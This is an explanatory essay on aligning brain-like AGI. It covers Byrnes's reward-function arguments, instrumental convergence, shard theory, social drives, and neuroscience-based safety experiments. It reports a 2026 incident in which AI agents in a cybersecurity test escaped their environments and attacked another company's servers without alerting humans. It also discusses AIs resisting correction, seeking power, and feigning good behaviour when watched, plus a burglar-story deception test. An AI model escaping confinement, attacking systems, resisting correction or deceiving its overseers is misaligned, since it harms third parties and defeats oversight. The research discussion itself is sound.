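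Developers might catch an earlier AI that was bad at hiding its intentions. Byrnes is willing to assume they would, but says they still wouldn't know how to fix it. He points out that researchers have had agents that ruthlessly pursue their scores for decades and have found no general cure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because video-game agents are easy to patch, so few people had a reason to look for a cure. A dangerous AI would attract far more effort, though perhaps with little time left.

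Testing an AI before release is also of limited use if it keeps learning afterwards. Byrnes compares developers to parents, who can shape how a child behaves at home but have much less influence once the child has spent years in a distant city. He thinks a brain-like AGI's eventual character would depend more on its reward function than on its upbringing.

### Instrumental convergence

The fear that an AI would resist correction depends partly on *instrumental convergence*, the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different long-term goals. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown would help an AI increase a bank balance or design a better solar cell. An AI could therefore seek power without any innate desire for it.

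Byrnes limits the idea to agents that care about the future state of the world, especially weeks or more ahead, because the benefits of gaining resources take time to appear. People also have other kinds of preferences, such as wanting to be honest in their current conversation. People with this mixture built science and the global economy, so he thinks a brain-like AGI might have a similar mixture and still be very capable. An AI with no long-term goals would be safer, but he expects it to achieve little and to lose out to a rival company's more ambitious system.

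Byrnes considers three reasons why an AI might still end up wholly ruthless: competition between AIs, competition between preferences within a single AI, and pressure from training. He calls all three "directionally valid", meaning that each makes ruthlessness more likely.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have defined the concept too loosely for it to predict much, and that on the best reading it predicts AI behaviour poorly. This criticism applies less to Byrnes's version, because he specifies which kinds of preference cause the problem. However, his version is also hard to test, because researchers cannot reliably determine an AI's long-term preferences.

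### Whether dangerous drives are optional

Hawkins used a picture of the brain much like Byrnes's to reach the opposite conclusion. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he compared the neocortex to a map, which contains knowledge but has no goals. He attributed greed and the will to survive to the "old brain", roughly Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Hawkins was trying to copy only the neocortex.

Byrnes agrees that a cortex on its own would be harmless, but says that nobody plans to use one that way. To do useful work, the machine would need something to supply its goals, and he thinks Hawkins paid too little attention to what that should be. He also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values, yet he identifies "we" with that model and hopes that "we" can build a better future in spite of the old brain. Byrnes holds that even the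 wish to understand the universe comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem.

Zador and LeCun made a related argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They described intelligence as a means of reaching goals and argued that it doesn't create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Our ancestors used intelligence to gain status, so we tend to confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. But female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. AI did not go through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They concluded that AI can serve whatever goals people set for it.

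They were right that an AI would not inherit a primate's ambition by default. But they left out instrumental convergence, which could give an AI a reason to seek power without any such ambition. They cited Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, but did not explain how to turn it into a goal that a machine would have.

Their point about natural selection may also depend on how people build AI. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI able to evolve might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. If programs copied themselves with variations, the programs that were harder to delete would tend to leave more copies, and something like a survival instinct could spread without anyone designing it.

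LeCun said more about goals in his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". In the design he proposed, a cost module scores the outcomes that the world model predicts, and the AI chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. One part of the module, the *intrinsic cost*, is built in and cannot change through learning. It plays the role of pain and hunger. The other part, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as Byrnes's Thought Assessors learn to predict innate reactions.

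LeCun's machine therefore has something like a Steering Subsystem. Byrnes replied that he had not found an intrinsic cost that would be safe for a powerful AI to minimise. Keeping the cost fixed prevents ordinary learning from corrupting it, but also from correcting any flaws in it. An AI with access to its own software might still change the cost, and the critic could misjudge an unfamiliar situation because it is learned.

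In 2026 LeCun is still pursuing this approach at AMI Labs, which says that its systems will be controllable and safe. In his July Q&A, Byrnes counted AMI Labs among the groups trying to build AGI in the most terrifying way possible. LeCun has long compared AI safety to the gradual engineering that made jet engines reliable. That comparison works only if engineers can keep correcting their mistakes, and an AI, unlike a jet engine, might plan ways to avoid being corrected.

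### Zador on hunger

Zador returned to the subject in October 2026 with *What AI can learn from hunger*, published in The Transmitter. He began with an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test. They broke out of their separate environments, and roughly 700 joined an attack nobody had asked for on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went back to work when another agent urged it on. A few agents quit, but almost none tried to alert a human.

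Zador concluded that the agents knew they were doing wrong but did not care. By "know" he means that a system internally represents that an action is harmful, and by "care" he means that this representation changes what the system does. The final round of a language model's training rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, but its effects are superficial and easily undone. Zador recommends learning from biological brains, in which a small set of wants keeps control over a much larger thinking system.

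His 2019 article with LeCun also treated wants as separate from intelligence, and gave this as a reason not to fear a takeover. In the 2026 essay, the same separation is a reason to worry about AI that lacks the right wants. The two positions are compatible, since an agent can attack a company without any urge to dominate. But the earlier article's assurance that robots "will remain under our command" is hard to reconcile with what happened at Hugging Face.

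Researchers could test whether an AI cares by Zador's definition, but an AI that avoided harm only because it expected to be caught would also pass. Byrnes considers this difference in motive crucial, because such an AI would stop behaving well once it could get away with harm.

The two men agree that a few innate drives can control a large learning system. Byrnes thinks this is why a bank-balance drive would be so dangerous, since it too could control the system permanently. Even in people, a drive that keeps its control does not always produce the result it evolved for. Hunger evolved to make us take in calories and still motivates us, but we have invented sweeteners that have none.

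## Whether human values or brain data can make AI safer

Byrnes treats human kindness as evidence that a safe reward function exists, but doubts it will be easy to find. Proponents of *shard theory* are more hopeful. They point out that most people grow up to care about others, although the genome cannot refer directly to the concept of another person. If people learn to care this indirectly, teaching an AI to care may be easier than pessimists fear.

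### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory with two colleagues in a series of essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). It starts from the idea that the brain learns by ordinary reinforcement, strengthening whatever thoughts led to a reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile produces a reward, so the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to tell a joke or meet the friend, become more likely in similar situations.

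Many such events build up a *shard*, an influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. A friendship shard might push a person towards plans that involve seeing friends, and another shard towards plans that lead to something sweet. On this view, a person has no single goal to maximise, and which values matter most depends on the situation.

Turner also argued that an agent trained by rewards doesn't necessarily want reward itself. People who have never tried heroin don't crave it, and many avoid it because they know it would change what they want. Similarly, an AI that had learned to value helping people might refuse a change that would make it care only about its score.

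The argument about the genome comes from Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). As with the mouse's hawk reflex, the genome can't encode in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent death or family, just as programmers can't know where an untrained network will store its concept of a tree. So although the genome can connect a face detector to the eye, it can't attach a reward directly to the thought of helping a friend.

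Turner considered whether people's concepts might end up in similar places in the cortex, so that an innate circuit could connect to them there. He thought people born blind were evidence against this. Their cortex develops very differently, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place, yet they still care about others. He put the chance that the genome can access several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, later 8%, and finally 3%.

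If Turner is right, human values come from simple rewards and a general learning process, both of which AI developers have. If he is wrong, evolution found some way to point at learned concepts, which developers might be able to copy, though he allowed that they might not. He thought either answer would be "enormous news" for alignment.

Commenters on Turner's essay described ways around the obstacle. For example, newly hatched birds follow a large moving object, which is usually their mother. The innate detector they use can be crude, because it only has to pick her out long enough for the brain to learn what she looks like. The body also has much older systems for regulating hunger and other needs, and the cortex can learn which objects affect their signals. These routes are indirect, so they don't refute Turner's narrow claim, but they suggest that evolution could have built a lot of machinery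 for social values.

In *Two paths forward*, a post in his introductory series, Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human families, sometimes with gruesome results. He thinks a good upbringing did not make up for the animals' lack of human drives.

Another objection comes from twin studies, which find that differences in people's values are partly heritable. But genes could cause these differences without encoding the values themselves, by changing how strongly people respond to rewards or how their brains learn. Mathematical skill is also heritable, though the genome doesn't encode algebra, and genes could affect it in the same ways.

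The two sides agree more than they seem to. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. That supports shard theory's claim that complex values can grow from something much simpler. But if Byrnes is right, a few of those thousands of lines determine whether someone is a kind person or a sociopath, and nobody knows what those few lines contain.

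It is also unclear whether shard theory would apply to AGI. A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans*, who had spent 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience, thought the theory described reinforcement-learning networks well but humans badly. He expected developers to add more sophisticated abilities on the way to AGI, and thought the theory's optimistic conclusions would hold only if they didn't.

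### Evolution as an analogy for training

Pessimists, including Yudkowsky and Soares, often compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured desires for things like sex and food because, in our ancestors' world, those desires led people to pass on their genes. Then people invented contraception, and many now have sex while deliberately avoiding pregnancy. If AI training works the same way, it could produce an intelligent agent that wants something other than what its developers selected for, and the developers might not notice until the agent gained new options.

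Pope rejected this comparison in "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI". Evolution changes the genome over generations, and the genome sets up a brain that then learns for decades. AI training changes a network's connections directly, so Pope considers a person's lifetime learning the right comparison. When he discussed shard theory on the podcast AXRP (2023), the podcast introduced the theory as a view that focuses on this similarity.

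Suppose a company rewards a brain-like AGI whenever a customer says that a problem is solved. If evolution is the right model for its training, the AGI may come to want customers to say this, and a more powerful version could find ways to make them say it without solving anything. If a human lifetime is the right model, the AGI would probably develop several values, as a person does in a job. It might like pleasing customers, enjoy hard problems and dislike leaving work unfinished. Some of these values might be the ones the company hoped for.

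In Pope's mapping, people who use contraception are still pursuing things that their rewards taught them to want, so their lifetime learning has not failed. The mismatch is between those rewards, which evolution shaped, and the spread of genes. Programmers would choose the rewards for a brain-like AGI, and they could also choose ones that don't match their goal.

This is why Byrnes can accept much of Pope's mapping and still be pessimistic. Like Pope, he compares lifetime learning to training, and the genome to an AGI's source code. Pope's argument is a good reason not to predict how AI training will go directly from the example of contraception, but developers would still need a good reward function.

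### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes describes two broad plans for making a brain-like AGI safe. For a *controlled AGI*, the designers choose a specific goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and shape the AGI's motives to match. For a *social-instinct AGI*, they work out which innate drives make people kind, leave out the harmful ones and build the rest into the AGI. They would not know exactly what the AGI would want, but they would trust the process that formed its desires.

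The plans can overlap. Designers of a controlled AGI might add social instincts as a safeguard against unexpected behaviour, and designers of a social-instinct AGI could inspect its thoughts while debugging it.

Programmers of a controlled AGI face Turner's problem in reverse. They can write a fixed circuit that detects sugar, but not one that detects "human flourishing", because the AGI has no such concept until it has learned about the world. Byrnes has suggested a workaround that he calls lousy. People would label the moments in videos that show flourishing. Programmers would then use the labels to train a Thought Assessor, and reward the AGI for thoughts that activate it.

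A clever AGI would eventually consider futures unlike anything in the videos. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. If people keep adding labels, the AGI may reach situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them. If people stop adding labels, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels lose their meaning. By 2026 Byrnes was much more pessimistic about controlled AGI than about social instincts.

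Byrnes does not promise that social instincts would make an AI safe either. A whole brain emulation would inherit one person's values, but a social-instinct AGI would have only the drives its builders had understood and copied. It would lack a human body and a human childhood, and it might have ten times as many neurons as a person. Designers could not assume it would behave like a human, so they would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings. Byrnes says no one has written the textbook on this yet.

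### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In 2024 Byrnes proposed that one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces much of human social motivation. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's effects into several kinds of reward. *Sympathy Reward* makes us feel good when a friend or someone we admire seems happy, and bad when they seem to suffer. *Approval Reward* makes us feel good when such people think well of us. The circuit works in reverse with enemies, so we enjoy their suffering or want to pick a fight. Byrnes would leave those reactions out of an AGI. As far as he knows, neuroscientists have not yet found the cells that switch the circuit between friend and enemy.

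Byrnes uses spiders to explain how an innate circuit could respond to a friend who isn't there. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is hiding nearby. If only the detector could trigger an unpleasant reaction, we would learn to stop the reaction by closing our eyes. Byrnes thinks a Thought Assessor, which learns to predict the detector's signal from our thoughts, can trigger the same reaction. Innate detectors for faces and voices could likewise train an assessor to respond to the thought of a person. This partly answers the objection about flourishing, since the circuit can use a learned concept that nobody programmed. But no innate cue identifies flourishing as clearly as a face identifies a person.

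Sympathy Reward can fail in several ways. It is often easier to stop feeling bad about someone's suffering by looking away, or by seeing the sufferer as an enemy or as less than human, than by helping. Sympathy can also extend too far, so an AGI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Even when sympathy is aimed at the right people, it favours making them feel good whether or not they agree to it. Byrnes warns that a powerful AGI with nothing else to restrain it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

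Approval Reward could restrain it. *Social drives 2* (2025) traces helpfulness, pride and respect for social norms to this reward. People can also get a little of the reward by imagining how they look to others, which Byrnes guesses some people do 10,000 times a day. He thinks this is how honesty can become part of someone's self-image. But the same reward leads people to lie, avoid blame and flatter. An AGI that wanted admiration above all could brainwash us into admiring it.

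Byrnes considered arguments on both sides of whether good behaviour that comes from Approval Reward would survive a large imbalance of power. People may be honest partly because they can picture getting caught, and a superintelligence could be sure that it wouldn't be. On the other hand, some people try to live up to a fictional character or a religious figure who will never catch them in a lie. He concluded that this good behaviour can survive, but not automatically.

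The two rewards also must be balanced. If Sympathy Reward were very strong, the AGI would seek pleasure for everyone at any cost, and if it were very weak, the AGI would hardly care about anyone's feelings. Byrnes infers that some range in between would work, though he doesn't know where it lies.

Byrnes's favourite plan is to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Designers would give the AGI a strong innate dislike of confusion, hoping it would come to admire people who explain things clearly and then take pride in being like them. It would advise people about the dangers of superintelligence without trying to please them. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the others he can think of seem worse.

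The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether an AI needs such human-like motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that an AI only has to behave safely in the situations where it actually gets a chance to do something dangerous. This is easier to achieve than human kindness, but he acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives fail to rule out.

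At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the simpler proposal of giving AI "maternal instincts", because the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI. Researchers have identified parenting circuits in rodents, so this drive may be easier to study than a general concern for humanity. But mothers' care is often selective. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after birth and butts away others, and an AI with a similar instinct might protect only its owner. Good mothers also often overrule their children, so an AI with maternal instincts might overrule people.

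### The NeuroAI roadmap

Byrnes's plans need a brain-like AGI, but neuroscience might also make other kinds of AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) collects eight proposals for doing so. Zador is one of its fifteen authors.

Some of the proposals use brain recordings, either to build detailed models of the visual system and copy whatever makes it hard to fool, or to train AI systems partly on people's brain activity. Others would simulate whole brains and bodies, or infer the brain's reward functions, which is close to what Byrnes wants. One would use the methods of neuroscience to inspect artificial networks, as Hassabis suggested in 2017.

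Mineault and colleagues prefer work that improves safety without making AI much more capable, and methods that can scale with more data. They put the most concrete engineering proposals first, beginning with models of the senses. They expect solving safety through detailed biophysical simulation to take many years and be very inefficient. They call many of the eight proposals embryonic.

They also ask whether humans are a good model for safe AI, given our wars and prejudices. They propose copying selected features, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate. Bostrom would call this partial copying, though they want researchers to understand each feature before using it. They acknowledge that some ways of copying the brain could increase the danger.

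### Tests on vision

The oldest evidence comes from image recognition. Someone who knows how a network works can change an image so slightly that people see no difference, but the network misidentifies it, for example by labeling a panda as a gibbon. Researchers call such images *adversarial images* and have tried to use brain data to make networks resist them.

In a 2019 study, "Learning from brains how to regularize machines", Zhe Li, Wieland Brendel and colleagues showed natural images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They then trained a network to classify images, penalizing it when its responses to two images were more or less similar than the mouse neurons' responses. The network did about as well as an ordinary one on clean images and much better on noisy ones. It also resisted adversarial images better.

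Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues tested a different method in 2020. They placed a fixed model of the primate primary visual cortex, with settings based on published recordings, in front of a standard network. Accuracy under adversarial attack rose from about 16 to 51 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 76 to 72 percent. Training directly on adversarial images gave similar accuracy under attack, about 52 percent, but cut accuracy on ordinary images to about 62 percent. The brain-based method therefore preserved more accuracy on ordinary images, although the network still failed on nearly half of the attacked images.

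Later work casts doubt on how much more copying the brain can help. In 2022 Chong Guo, Michael Lee and colleagues designed adversarial images for individual neurons in the visual systems of monkeys. The neurons were about as easy to disturb as artificial networks trained on adversarial images. Monkeys may still recognise objects reliably by combining many neurons, but a network that copied single neurons perfectly might gain little robustness. But in 2024 Zhenan Shao and colleagues, using human brain scans, found that networks became more robust as they matched later stages of human visual processing.

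These experiments concern how accurately a system sees. That matters for a self-driving car, but an AI that recognises people perfectly could still try to harm them.

Brain data can also increase capability. In 2025, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva reported that training speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories improved the models' performance on tasks that depend on meaning. This improvement is useful but doesn't obviously make the models safer, which shows why Mineault and colleagues want to weigh each proposal's effect on capability.

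### A test on deception

The experiment closest to the dispute about motives is based on an idea from research on empathy. Some of the same brain activity occurs when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. Marc Carauleanu, Michael Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio reasoned that an AI might deceive people less if it represented them in a way more like how it represents itself. They called the method *self-other overlap* and published results for language models in December 2024.

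The researchers trained each model on pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, to make its internal activity more alike for the two. Then they tested it with a story in which a burglar asks the model which of two rooms to enter. One room contains an expensive object and the other a cheap one. They counted an answer as deceptive if it sent the burglar to the cheap object.

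| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model showed no loss of general ability, and the larger ones lost a little. The team also found less deception in simple game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning.

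The drop is large, but its meaning is less clear. A model that partly confused itself with the burglar might name the expensive room because that is where it would go. This answer would count as honest even if the model had no goal of telling the truth. The story is also an odd test of empathy, because a kind person might lie to a burglar to protect the owner.

These models were also far less capable than today's best systems, and they had no long-term plan that honesty would have undermined. To predict people well, a more capable AI would need to distinguish their beliefs and wishes from its own. It might therefore learn to represent itself and others similarly in simple stories but separately when making plans, and testing it on more stories about burglars would not reveal the difference.
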